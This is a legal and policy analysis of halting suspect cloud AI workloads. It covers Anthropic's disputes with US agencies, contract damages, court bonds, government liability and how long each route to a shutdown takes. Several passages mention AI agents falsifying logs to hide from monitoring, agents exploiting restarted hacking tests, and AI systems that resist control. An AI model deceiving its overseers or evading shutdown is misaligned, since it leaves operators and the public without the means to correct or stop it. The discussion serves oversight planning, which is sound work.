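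Relief is also hard to get while such a case continues. *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI* (Tillman, 2026) reports that Judge Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26, writing that they appeared "designed to punish" Anthropic, and that the government appealed. But on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. The judges gave more weight to the military's needs during an active conflict than to a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

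Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing on October 13. It argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that all its judges would probably rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings for the executive branch. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

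### Legion LegalTech's suit

Legion LegalTech is testing whether a customer can challenge a government order addressed to its supplier. On June 23, 2026, it sued over the Commerce Department letter that had led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and said it would also seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes its claim to a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, on which it had built its platform. The company said that every day without the model made it less able to survive (Thubron, *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*).

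Legion argues that the order went beyond the export-control statute. Just Security calls the order's breadth unprecedented, which gives that argument some support. But the statute exempts export-control decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal agencies in court, so Legion has to show that Commerce plainly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. *O'Bannon* would also be an obstacle to a due process claim, because the letter restricted Anthropic and affected Legion only through Anthropic's response.

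Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so the court may have nothing left to cancel. Legion could argue that Commerce might impose such controls again. The suit's current status is unclear.

### A minimum procedure for restoration

A provider can give suspended customers better protection than the law requires by writing a restoration procedure into its contract. It needs at least five parts:

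1. **Reasons.** The provider tells the customer which job, account or key it suspects, what it observed and which contract term or law it is relying on. It also discloses any government request, unless the law forbids that. It can keep its detection methods secret, but the customer must know enough to answer.
2. **A named reviewer.** Someone who did not order the halt, and who has the power to reverse it, hears the customer's side. The customer can reach this person by phone, without signing in to the suspended account.
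3. **A deadline.** The reviewer decides within 24 hours if the halt has taken down a live service, and within two business days otherwise. If nobody decides in time, the halt shrinks to the suspected job and the customer's other services return.
4. **Access to data.** The customer gets a read-only copy of its unaffected data within a day and can revoke its own keys immediately. The provider keeps a separate copy of the evidence that the customer cannot alter, and holds back any stolen data or dangerous model weights.
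5. **A staged restart.** The provider first restores the customer's ability to sign in and replace keys, with all computing still off. The customer's unrelated services come next, starting with any that the others depend on. The suspected job restarts last, from a checked copy and without internet access, while someone watches it. The provider sets a time for removing the remaining limits.

A staged restart protects outsiders as well as the customer. In July 2026, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests too early. A trial run without a network connection might have exposed the remaining weakness before the agents could use it.

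If a government ordered the halt, the provider cannot lift it alone. The reviewer should then send the customer's evidence to the responsible official by the same deadline, and ask in writing what the customer must show to get the order lifted.

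## Who pays when a shutdown was a mistake

A customer whose workload is halted by mistake loses whatever it would have earned during the halt, even if the workload is later restored. It can try to recover that money from the provider, whoever asked a court to order the halt, the government or an insurer. It will usually recover only a small part.

### Claims against the provider

The customer must first show that the provider broke the contract. AWS owes no damages for acting on a reasonable suspicion that later proved wrong. If the decision was unreasonable, three clauses in AWS's customer agreement limit what the customer can claim:

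- **Section 4.2** denies the customer service credits, the discounts AWS normally gives after an outage.
- **Section 9.1** rules out claims for indirect losses, for lost profits, revenue, customers or goodwill, for the value of the customer's content, and for the services being unavailable.
- **Section 9.2** caps any other claim at what the customer paid, in the 12 months before the liability arose, for the services that gave rise to it.

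Suppose an American online retailer pays AWS $3 million a year, and AWS unreasonably suspends the retailer's account for six days. The retailer loses $12 million in revenue and spends $400,000 on overtime and temporary servers elsewhere.

The retailer cannot recover any of the $12 million, because section 9.1 excludes lost revenue and unavailability. Even without that clause, a court would normally award only lost profit, which is less than lost revenue because the retailer did not have to buy and ship the goods it failed to sell. The retailer also gets no service credits. Six days offline in a 30-day month means 80% uptime, and AWS normally credits the whole month's charge for rented servers when uptime falls below 95%, which could have been worth up to $250,000.

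The $400,000 is a direct loss and falls below the $3 million cap, so the retailer can claim it. AWS might reply that this spending also resulted from the services being unavailable. If the retailer wins that argument, it recovers about 3% of its total loss of $12.4 million. If AWS had suspended only one service, for which the retailer paid $300,000 a year, the cap would be $300,000.

The retailer would normally have to bring its claim before an arbitrator instead of a court. Under section 7.1, customers must also cover AWS's losses from third-party claims over their use of the services, and the cap does not apply to those payments. If the retailer's own clients sued AWS over the outage, AWS could try to recover its losses from the retailer.

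If a government ordered the halt, section 11.3 excuses AWS for failures caused by "acts or orders of government" beyond its reasonable control. A request that AWS could have refused fits those words less well, so providers have another reason to insist on a written order.

#### Laws that can override the contract

For accounts in EU countries, the AWS agreement does not limit either side's liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Gross negligence means, roughly, a serious disregard of an obvious risk. One wrong automated flag would probably be ordinary carelessness. If AWS left a German retailer offline for five more days after the retailer had sent logs that cleared it, that might be gross negligence, and the retailer could then claim its full lost profit.

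American customers have no such exception in their contract. Washington state law governs the contract, and courts there presume that limits on damages between businesses are fair. The limit in Section 9.2 does not apply where the law forbids it, but the customer would have to persuade the arbitrator that the law forbids it.

Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 is more generous to customers. A business that contracts on its own standard terms can limit its liability for breach only as far as is reasonable, and must prove that the limit is reasonable. A court considers, among other things, whether the business could have insured itself against the loss. But British customers of AWS contract with its Luxembourg company under Luxembourg law, and the act overrides a choice of foreign law only if a party imposed it mainly to evade the act. The act is therefore more useful against a provider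 whose contract is under English law. AWS's British customers also do not get the exception for gross negligence, because Britain is outside the EU.

Under the EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, an unfair term that one business imposes on another does not bind the customer. A term is unfair if it excludes liability for intentional acts or gross negligence, and is presumed unfair if it stops a customer from getting a copy of its own data. But these rules cover only terms about access to data, the use of data, and liability for breaking data-related obligations, so they would help a customer locked out of its files more than one whose training run stopped. The customer must also have tried to negotiate the term and failed, so a record of the attempt would be useful.

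### Claims against the person who asked for a court order

Under Rule 65(c), a private applicant for a restraining order or injunction in an American federal court normally has to deposit money with the court or buy a bond. The amount must be what the judge considers enough to cover the costs and damages of any party wrongly restrained. If that party had the right all along to do what the order stopped, it can claim its proven losses from the deposit or bond.

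The judge often sets the bond after hearing only the applicant, who wants it to be low. In its case against the BadBox 2.0 botnet, Google posted a $75,000 bond. The order from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York allowed Google to ask hosting companies to disable servers completely and suspend all services to the defendants. The amount was probably adequate because the defendants were criminals who were unlikely to claim it in court. But a lawful company that lost $12 million under a similar order with the same bond would recover about 0.6% of its loss, because the bond usually caps damages. In *W.R. Grace v. Local 759* (1983), the Supreme Court noted that a party harmed by a mistaken injunction has no claim for damages without a bond. A restrained customer should therefore ask for a larger bond at its first court appearance.

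Courts and officials have differed on when payment is due. Under the Justice Department's *Civil Resource Manual 214. Injunctions*, liability on the security depends on a final judgment. But the federal appeals court in New York held that a finding of wrongful restraint was enough, according to Justia's *U.S. D.I.D. Corp. v. Windstream Communications, Inc* (2014). The applicant in that case had obtained a restraining order, failed to get an injunction and then dropped its suit. Under this ruling, an applicant cannot avoid paying just by dropping its suit.

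A customer that asks a judge to keep its service running may have to post security too. Global NAPs, a telecoms company, obtained an order that stopped Verizon from disconnecting it over unpaid fees while it appealed. It lost the appeal, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit upheld the release of $16 million in security to Verizon.

In England, an applicant for a shutdown order normally gives an undertaking in damages, which is a promise to the court to pay for losses the order causes if the court later decides that the applicant should. The amount is usually uncapped, so a company that proved a $12 million loss could recover all of it. The judge can require the applicant to back the promise with a bank guarantee, and can extend the promise to cover losses to people outside the case, such as other tenants on the same machines.

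Requiring applicants to promise unlimited compensation makes them careful, but it can also keep genuine victims away from court. A small clinic under attack might not dare to promise to cover a large technology company's losses.

### No-IP, 2014

Many people who lose service under a court order are not parties to the case. In June 2014 Microsoft went to a federal court in Nevada over No-IP, a service that gives a home or small-business computer a permanent internet name even though its numerical address keeps changing. Criminals were using such names to control infected Windows computers. Richard Boscovich, a Microsoft lawyer, wrote that the company had detected the two types of malware involved more than 7.4 million times in a year.

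Microsoft applied for a court order on June 19 without notifying No-IP's owner, Vitalwerks. On June 26 the court gave it control of 23 of No-IP's domains. Microsoft planned to block the harmful names under those domains and leave the rest working. When it took over on June 30, its systems failed to pass on the legitimate traffic.

The two companies described the scale of the problem very differently:

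| Point | Microsoft | No-IP |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful names | More than 18,400 | About 2,000 still active on June 30 |
| Innocent users affected | "Some customers" | 1.8 million customers with nearly 5 million names |
| Earlier warnings | Numerous reports by security firms, with too little response | No contact from Microsoft before the seizure |

Krebs on Security (2014) reports both counts of harmful names. No-IP's marketing manager said the company first heard of Microsoft's concerns at 7 a.m. on June 30, when someone delivered the court order to its chief executive's home. She said four million names were offline that day, and two weeks later No-IP (2014) put the figure at nearly 5 million. Even if Microsoft's count of harmful names was right, they made up only about 0.4% of that larger total.

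Microsoft began handing back the domains after two days. *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* (Lemos, 2014) reports that No-IP had all 23 by July 3 and expected every user to be back online by July 4. The companies settled on July 9. Microsoft accepted that Vitalwerks had not knowingly been involved and blamed the outages on a technical error. Vitalwerks agreed to the permanent shutdown of the names criminals had used. The Register (2014) describes the settlement as confidential, so it is not publicly known whether Microsoft paid anything.

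The digital-rights group EFF criticised Microsoft for giving no notice, but acknowledged that the seizure took down two nasty botnets. One affected user was a student whose newly published phone app stopped working and drew bad reviews. Another could no longer check on his elderly father through the family's security cameras. The users had little prospect of compensation, because Rule 65(c) provides security for a wrongly restrained "party" and they were not parties. Even if they had qualified, a bond as large as Google's would have paid each of the 1.8 million customers about four cents.

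An applicant seeking to take over or halt a shared service should first test its replacement system at full load. The judge could also require the applicant to set money aside for innocent users and publish a simple way for them to claim it.

### Claims against the government

Rule 65(c) does not require the United States to give security, as noted in the restraining order that the FTC (2009) obtained against the hosting company Pricewert. English courts do not normally require an undertaking from a public authority enforcing the law either, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Financial Services Authority v Sinaloa Gold* (2013). A customer harmed by a government's mistake therefore needs another ground for compensation.

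#### The United States

People can sue the US government for damages only where Congress has allowed it. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows suits over the negligence of federal employees, but its discretionary-function exception excludes policy judgements, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". Under *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the exception applies if the official had a choice and policy considerations could guide that kind of choice. Both conditions would nearly always be met when an official decides whether an alert justifies stopping a cluster.

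The exception would not protect an official who skipped a step a statute required. It might not protect one who shut down the wrong company by mistyping an account number either, because a typing error involves no policy judgment. But the act also excludes claims for interference with contract rights, and a customer's complaint will often be such a claim.

The Constitution separately requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. In *AmeriSource v. United States* (2008), prosecutors had seized about $150,000 worth of prescription drugs as evidence against a pharmacy. The drugs belonged to a wholesaler that nobody suspected of a crime. Prosecutors never used them at the trial, and by the time the case ended the wholesaler could no longer sell them. The federal appeals court that hears such claims held that the government owed the wholesaler nothing, because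 a seizure to enforce the criminal law is not a taking for public use, even if the owner is innocent.

If the FBI held a company's model weights or GPUs as evidence for a year, the company would face the same obstacle, even if they lost most of their value in that time. It would have a stronger claim if the government had used the GPUs for its own computing, because that would be a public use.

The law may change. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case of a Texas woman whose house police had wrecked while pursuing a fugitive, but two justices wrote that it remained an important and complex question whether the government must pay for destroying property in this way.

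The Equal Access to Justice Act lets a business customer with no more than 500 employees and a net worth of up to $7 million recover its legal costs if it wins its case and the government's position was not substantially justified. The Act does not cover lost revenue.

#### Australia

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act gives a company and its officers, employees and agents immunity for obeying an action direction in good faith. Therefore, if a minister orders a Sydney GPU provider to pause a harmless job, the customer cannot recover its losses from the provider.

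The act provides compensation if its operation results in an "acquisition of property" on unjust terms. Australian courts read that phrase narrowly. In a 2012 case on plain cigarette packets, Australia's High Court held that depriving tobacco companies of the use of their trademarks was not enough, because the government had not gained any property. Pausing a job also gives the government no property, so the customer would probably bear the loss alone, though it might have a claim if officials took its model or its machines. Britain's proposed new clause 12 goes further and would let the High Court there order compensation in some cases.

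### Claims against an insurer

Cyber insurance can replace income that a customer loses during an outage, including an outage at a supplier. These policies usually have a waiting period and often set a lower maximum payout for supplier outages.

Suppose the retailer in the AWS example has insurance that covers up to $5 million in losses from supplier outages, after a 12-hour wait. Its lost income over the six days, after subtracting saved costs, is $9 million, or $1.5 million a day. The policy does not cover the $750,000 lost in the first 12 hours. The insurer pays $5 million of the remaining $8.25 million, far more than the retailer could get from AWS.

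A customer's insurance policy may not cover a mistaken shutdown. Many policies require a cyberattack or a technical failure, and a provider's deliberate suspension of a customer is neither. Many also exclude losses from a government order to seize or shut down a system. A customer should ask its insurer to expressly cover mistaken suspensions by a provider.

A provider may have insurance against customers' claims, but it covers only what the provider legally owes, so the limits in the contract still apply. They also apply if the customer's insurer pays the customer and then tries to recover the money from the provider.

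### The cost of doing nothing

A provider that leaves a dangerous workload running may instead face claims from people the workload harms. In American and English law, a business normally has no duty to protect strangers from what someone else does. The argument for a duty is stronger when the business knows of a specific danger and can stop it. Jane Doe's suit against OpenAI relies partly on the allegation that the company restored an account it had deactivated.

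The No-IP case offers some support for such claims. Techdirt's *Dangerous Ruling* (2014) quotes the judge's finding that Microsoft would probably win its claim that No-IP had negligently enabled the criminals and done too little to fix the problem. Techdirt objected that this conflicted with laws protecting service providers from liability for what their users do. The finding is weak authority because the judge had heard only from Microsoft, and the parties settled before anyone could test it.

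In European law, liability depends more on what the provider knows. Under the Digital Services Act, a hosting service is not liable for a customer's illegal content or activity if it does not know about it or acts promptly once it does. A vague alert may not count as knowledge, but a detailed complaint from a hospital, with times and addresses, may well count, and a provider that ignores it can lose its protection.

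Under the same section 7.1, AWS can try to pass a victim's claim on to the customer that caused it, but this is worth little if the customer is a shell company with no money.

The US government seldom owes damages when its officials fail to act, because the discretionary-function exception covers a failure to use discretion as well as its use.

#### Protection for acting in good faith

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 requires courts to promptly dismiss suits against American companies for monitoring computer systems for threats or sharing threat information, provided the companies followed the act's rules, according to the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024). The section does not mention suspending a customer. It also states that the act creates no duty to warn anyone or to act on information received, so a victim cannot use the act to sue a provider that ignored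 a warning.

The act authorises companies to use defensive measures to protect their own rights or property, according to the text on the government website GovInfo. But its ban on lawsuits covers monitoring and sharing, not the use of those measures. The definition of a defensive measure also excludes anything that destroys or substantially harms another party's data without consent, so the act would not protect a provider that deleted a customer's model weights.

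As of early December 2026, the act was in force only until December 11. It first expired on September 30, 2025. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains that a law signed on February 3 renewed it retroactively until September 30, 2026. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap then extended it to December 11. The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the act for ten years, but the Senate version would not, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). Anyone who relies on the act after December 11 will need to check whether Congress has extended it again. The February renewal covered the earlier gap, but Congress doesn't have to cover another one.

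Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, protects online services that in good faith block material they consider objectionable. A provider might rely on it after removing malware. The section less clearly covers stopping a computing job because of what the job is doing. Protection can also depend on the provider's motive. In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the section did not protect a security company that had allegedly blocked a competitor's software to gain an advantage.

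### Who stops too soon and who waits too long

People who do not bear the full cost of a mistake may set the wrong threshold for a halt. Suppose a mistaken halt would cost the retailer its $12.4 million (C), while halting now, if the alert is right, would prevent $20 million of damage to other companies (H). Under the earlier rule, C/(C + H), a halt is justified only if the alert is at least about 38% likely to be right.

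A provider that would owe the retailer only $400,000 for a mistake, and expects to pay victims $2 million if it waits, has a threshold of about 17%, which gives it a financial reason to stop too soon. If a mistake would also drive away a customer worth $3 million, and the provider expects to pay victims only $200,000, its threshold rises to about 94%, and it has a reason to wait too long. The same contract can therefore encourage a provider to suspend small customers too soon and large customers too late.

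| Who decides | Cost of a mistaken halt to them | Cost of waiting to them | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Little in damages, but perhaps a lost customer | Little, unless it knew of the danger | Too soon for small customers, too late for large ones |
| Private applicant in the US | Usually no more than the bond | Its own continuing losses | Too soon if the bond is small |
| Private applicant in England | Possibly the whole loss | Its own continuing losses | Too late if it cannot afford the risk |
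| Government official | Rarely any damages | Public blame if an attack succeeds | Too soon, especially after a well-known attack |
| The customer itself | Its own delay and lost revenue | Victims' claims, often much later | Too late |

### A safe harbour or a compensation fund

A statutory safe harbour would protect a provider from claims if it met set conditions when it halted a workload. It would add limited protection for a provider like AWS, because the contract already excludes liability for most of the customer's losses. It would matter more for claims of gross negligence in Europe, and for smaller providers whose contracts protect them less well.

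Legal protection for providers that halt a workload might lead them to check alerts even less carefully. Congress could therefore limit the protection to the first 48 hours and require the provider to stop as little as possible, preserve the evidence and give the customer reasons. The protection should not cover a provider that uses an alert as a pretext to halt a competitor's work. Congress could also protect a provider that investigated an alert properly and decided not to act. That would reduce the pressure to halt everything, but it would leave the victims of a wrong decision without a claim against the provider.

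A compensation fund would pay customers for mistaken halts without making them prove fault. Its cost would depend mainly on how much each halt stopped. In the earlier example, a detector raised 999 false alerts among 100,000 workloads, and pausing a harmless job cost $50,000. Compensation would come to about $50 million, or $500 for each workload monitored. If every false alert instead led the provider to close a whole account, at a cost of $2 million, the fund would need about $2 billion, or $20,000 for each workload. A levy on computing could plausibly pay for narrow pauses, but not for routine account closures.

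Providers would have less reason to avoid false alerts if the fund covered the whole loss, so they should pay part of each claim. If an official ordered the halt, the government should pay that part instead. The fund could refuse claims from customers who had lied about what their workload was doing.

Congress combined a compensation fund with legal protection in a 1986 law. A tax on vaccines funds payments to people injured by certain vaccines, and the law shields manufacturers from most lawsuits. A similar scheme for computing would let a provider halt a workload quickly on reasonable suspicion without leaving an innocent customer to bear the loss.

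## How long each route takes

The harm from a dangerous workload can grow until someone stops it, so anyone choosing between a contract, a court and a government needs to know how long each takes. The delay after an alert has four parts:

- **Establishing the facts (F):** finding out what the job is doing and which machines it runs on.
- **Obtaining authority (A):** getting permission from a manager, judge or official.
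- **Reaching someone who can act (R):** finding a person with access to the machines.
- **Carrying out the halt (H):** pausing the job or cutting its connections.

If each part has to wait for the one before, the total delay is

T = F + A + R + H

The total is shorter if the parts overlap, for example if a lawyer drafts an application while engineers are still reading the logs.

Several routes can also run at once. Suppose a provider would take 6 hours to suspend a workload and a court would take 20 hours to order it. A victim who tries both immediately waits 6 hours, or 20 if the provider refuses. A victim who calls a lawyer only after the provider refuses, 6 hours in, waits 26 hours. But a step that all the routes share delays every one of them. If they all depend on a log file that takes 10 hours to arrive, none can finish sooner than that.

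### An alert at 02:10 on a Saturday

Suppose a monitoring system warns a US cloud provider and a hospital in Cork that a job on 512 GPUs seems to be breaking into the hospital's network. The GPUs are in the provider's data centre near Dublin. A reseller in Singapore sold the capacity to a company registered in Delaware, and nobody involved knows who owns that company.

At 02:10 UTC on a Saturday in winter, most of the offices that could help have closed for the weekend. It is 10:10 on Saturday in Singapore, 21:10 on Friday in Washington, and 18:10 on Friday at the provider's head office in Seattle.

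Finding a company's owners could take weeks. Delaware does not require companies to name their owners when they register, and in March 2025 the US Treasury stopped requiring American companies to report theirs. But a provider can suspend an account without knowing who is behind it, and a court can make an order against unknown defendants.

The ranges that follow are rough estimates, and they assume that the route succeeds.

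### The provider and the reseller

The provider's on-call engineer first checks whether the attack comes from this job, which might take between 15 minutes and 4 hours. Getting approval takes up to an hour, or no time if the engineer already has authority to pause a job. Finding someone with access to the cluster takes 5 to 30 minutes, and pausing the job takes 1 to 30 minutes. The total is between about 20 minutes and 6 hours, and the first check takes the longest.

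In July 2026, OpenAI took just over five and a half hours to begin stopping its own hacking tests after an alert. A provider knows less about a customer's job than OpenAI knew about its tests, but its contract with the customer may let it act on suspicion. A provider can also take much longer to act, as Microsoft did when it suspended services to an Israeli military customer 50 days after the first press report.

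The customer's logs may not show what happened. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent gives false logs to the company running it, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The provider should therefore compare those logs with its own network records.

The question to the customer would also have to go through the reseller. If the reseller has no weekend staff, nobody in Singapore reads it until 09:00 on Monday, almost 47 hours after the alert. A halt that waits for the reseller could take from an hour to four days, nearly all of it spent reaching people. The provider can avoid this delay by suspending the job at the same time as it notifies the reseller.

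### Courts and police

If the provider does nothing, the hospital can ask the Irish High Court for an injunction without notice. Its engineers need 2 to 12 hours to collect evidence from the hospital's own systems. Its lawyers then prepare a sworn statement and get a hearing, which is the longest step and might take 4 hours to 7 days. The court can hear urgent applications outside its normal hours. Delivering the order to someone who can act on it takes another 30 minutes to 6 hours, and halting the workload takes 15 minutes to 2 hours. The total is about 7 hours to 8 days.

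American courts have granted comparable orders within a day of the application (Coreflood) and as late as a week after it (No-IP). These times exclude preparation, which can take much longer than the court's decision. The hospital would have to start preparing on Saturday morning.

A court can also refuse the order because the applicant waited too long to ask for it. On July 29, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal judge for a temporary restraining order against a Minnesota law on apps that make fake nude images, three days before the law was due to take effect. The judge refused within about two days, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, which suggested that the harm was not immediate (Techdirt quotes the ruling). A hospital that spends a week trying to persuade the provider should be ready to explain why it did not go to court sooner.

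The Irish police could apply for a search warrant under the country's 2017 law on computer crime. This route might take 8 to 60 hours in total: 4 to 24 hours to establish enough facts, 1 to 12 to get the warrant, 2 to 12 to reach the site with technical staff, and 1 to 12 to stop the machines. Removing the hardware would be impractical, since 512 GPUs typically fill 64 servers weighing about 130 kilograms each. Officers would do better to have the provider pause the job and copy its data.

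A judge's approval may be the quickest step in this route. Utah judges approved half of all search warrants in 2016 within ten minutes of receiving them, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2018). Before the state introduced electronic applications, an officer could spend hours travelling to a judge for a signature.

### Government orders

The US Commerce Department could send the provider a letter saying that it needs an export licence to keep serving the customer. It sent such a letter to Anthropic in June 2026, three days after the public release of Fable 5, and the company disabled its models within hours. But officials already knew that product, because the government had tested and approved it before its release, according to a person close to Anthropic quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

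In the Irish case, the owners are unknown, so officials could take between a day and six weeks to find grounds to suspect a prohibited foreign user. Approving and delivering the letter and carrying out the halt might add between 6 hours and 4 days, for a total of about 30 hours to six and a half weeks. Even if the owners turned out to be Chinese, the November 2026 rule on rented chips probably would not help, because its threshold equals about 760 Nvidia H100s.

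A European regulator could instead use its powers under the NIS2 directive. It would first have to work out which country is responsible, because NIS2 assigns a cloud provider to the country of its main EU establishment, which may not be Ireland. An instruction could then take between about 11 hours and 25 days. The longest step is obtaining authority, especially if the regulator has to send the provider its preliminary findings and wait for a reply.

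If the hospital were in Lyon, French investigators would also need Ireland's help. Ireland does not take part in the European Investigation Order, so they would have to use mutual legal assistance, which is slower. Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026) surveyed judges and prosecutors about their main problems with requests made in 2024. For requests to other EU countries, 38% named the length of mutual legal assistance and 25% named the lack of timely replies in urgent cases. For requests outside the EU, the figures were 73% and 38%. The survey did not measure how long requests took.

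The EU's new e-Evidence rules let French authorities bypass this procedure, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy explains, but only to obtain data. The rules could therefore help identify the customer but not stop the job.

Cutting the electricity might not stop the job quickly either. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. They conclude that if American companies will not act voluntarily, the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts.

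### The routes compared

The table separates what the rules require, what has happened and what is only estimated. "No figure" means this comparison lacks a time, though someone may have measured it.

| Route | Deadline in law or contract | Observed time | Estimate for the Irish job | Slowest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider suspends the job | AWS may act at once; Google normally gives 24 hours' warning | 5½ hours (OpenAI's own tests); 50 days (Microsoft's customer) | 20 minutes to 6 hours | Facts |
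| Provider waits for the reseller | No figure | No figure | 1 hour to 4 days | Reaching someone |
| Court order without notice | None for the judge's decision | 1 to 7 days from application to order, in US cases | 7 hours to 8 days | Authority |
| Police warrant | None for the judge's decision | Half approved within 10 minutes in Utah; no figure for the halt | 8 to 60 hours | Facts |
| US Commerce Department letter | Takes effect on notice | 3 days from product release to letter, then hours to comply | 30 hours to 6½ weeks | Facts |
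| NIS2 instruction | A reasonable time for the provider's reply, except in emergencies | No figure | 11 hours to 25 days | Authority |
| French request to Ireland | None for a halt | About 10 months for evidence from the US (2013); no figure for Ireland | 3 days to 10 months | Authority |

The table has no measurements of how quickly providers answer outside complaints or how long they take to pause a large cluster, so those estimates are the least certain.

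The provider's route is probably the fastest, but the hospital should immediately call its own lawyers, the police and the provider, and give all three the same evidence. One person should coordinate them so that nobody cuts the power while someone else is copying the machines' memory.

### Faster decisions and less scrutiny

Prepared forms and on-call judges can remove much of the wait for authority. In Utah, a police officer fills in an electronic template, and the system alerts the duty judge by email, pager or text message. The judge can then review the application from anywhere.

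The risk of fast warrant review is that judges stop examining applications closely. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) studied 33,465 applications that Utah officers submitted between March 2017 and January 2020. The median review took three minutes and three seconds from the moment the judge opened the file, enough time for an average adult to read about 730 words, or roughly three double-spaced pages. Judges spent no longer on long applications than on short ones, and eventually approved 98% of warrants. The median refusal took almost seven minutes, more than twice as long as the median approval.

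The researchers suspect that judges did not read many of the approved applications carefully or in full. But judges read familiar forms quickly, and the study had no independent standard for how long a proper review should take. Few judges will have seen an application about a GPU cluster, though. A provider or hospital can draft an affidavit in advance that explains how the machines work and how to pause them. The draft should leave the evidence, the innocent explanations and the effect on other customers blank, so that someone has to think about them each time.

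Providers and governments can also save time by consulting fewer people. A provider that lets its on-call engineer pause a job saves up to an hour in the Irish case, but loses a manager's second opinion. It can partly make up for this by requiring a manager to confirm the pause soon afterwards. The Commerce Department sent its June letter to Anthropic without a formal interagency review. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the law did not require one, S&P Global reports. A review would have taken time, but would have let other agencies question the evidence or suggest a narrower order.

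### Knowing whom to call

Many police forces route their requests to technology companies through one specialised unit, so the companies know who is contacting them. Europol and Eurojust found that these units made requests more likely to succeed and that most officers were satisfied with them. Large providers have their own teams to answer the police, but those teams are under pressure. In a sample of companies, emergency requests for data from EU authorities rose by 32% in 2024 to 28,608, or about 78 a day.

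A dedicated emergency line can weaken the check on who is calling. In March 2022 Bloomberg reported that Apple and Meta had given customer data to hackers who forged emergency requests from the police. Someone could use the same trick to shut down a competitor's servers. The provider should call back on a number it already has on file, which takes a few minutes.

Officials also need to know which procedures exist. In the Europol and Eurojust survey, 40% of police respondents were not at all familiar with the new e-Evidence rules, and only 8% were very familiar with them. An officer who does not know that the rules set an eight-hour deadline for emergencies may send a request that takes months.

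### Automatic halts

A provider can remove nearly all the delay by letting software stop a job. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends automatic "circuit-breakers" for accidents, such as AI agents interacting too quickly for people to supervise. These should be easy to reset, like the automatic halts on stock exchanges. For an AI system that deliberately resists control, the paper recommends increasingly severe steps, which people authorise while continuing to check the facts.

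In the Irish case, an automatic rule could cut the job's outside connection as soon as the job attacked another network. No person would first check for an innocent explanation, such as a security test the hospital had ordered, so the rule should also page an engineer at once.

### Exercises and drills

Simulated crises suggest that responders can act before they know everything. In 2025 the research organisation RAND ran the same two-hour exercise four times, with 50 participants in total, 17 of them current or former US officials. The players acted as the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). They did not know who was responsible until the second half, set a week later, when they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack.

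The players wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. But whoever was behind the attack, they thought it worth isolating data centres that might be compromised. The same reasoning applies to the job in Ireland, where the provider can cut the network connection without waiting to learn who owns the Delaware company. The players also complained that the government had no detailed plan for shutting systems down, and they were unsure how it would coordinate with the companies that run them. The week between the exercise's two halves was scripted, so it does not show how long a real investigation would take.

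The US cybersecurity agency CISA has practised cooperating directly with companies. Its first AI exercise, on June 13, 2024, lasted four hours and brought together more than 50 experts from government and industry, according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024). A second exercise tested a draft playbook with AI companies and operators of essential services. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* lists the aims as exploring how to share information, examining companies' procedures and finding improvements. Kong's *Annual Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise features AI cyberthreats for the first time* (2026) reports that Singapore included AI threats in its national cyber-defence exercise for the first time in November 2026.

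A provider could also time a drill. It would start an alert at 02:10 on a Saturday without warning the staff, and record when they established the facts, obtained authority, reached the right engineer and stopped a harmless test job. The drill should include the reseller and the number the police would call. Unlike the other ways to save time, practice removes no safeguard, provided the staff also rehearse cases where the right decision is to leave the job running.
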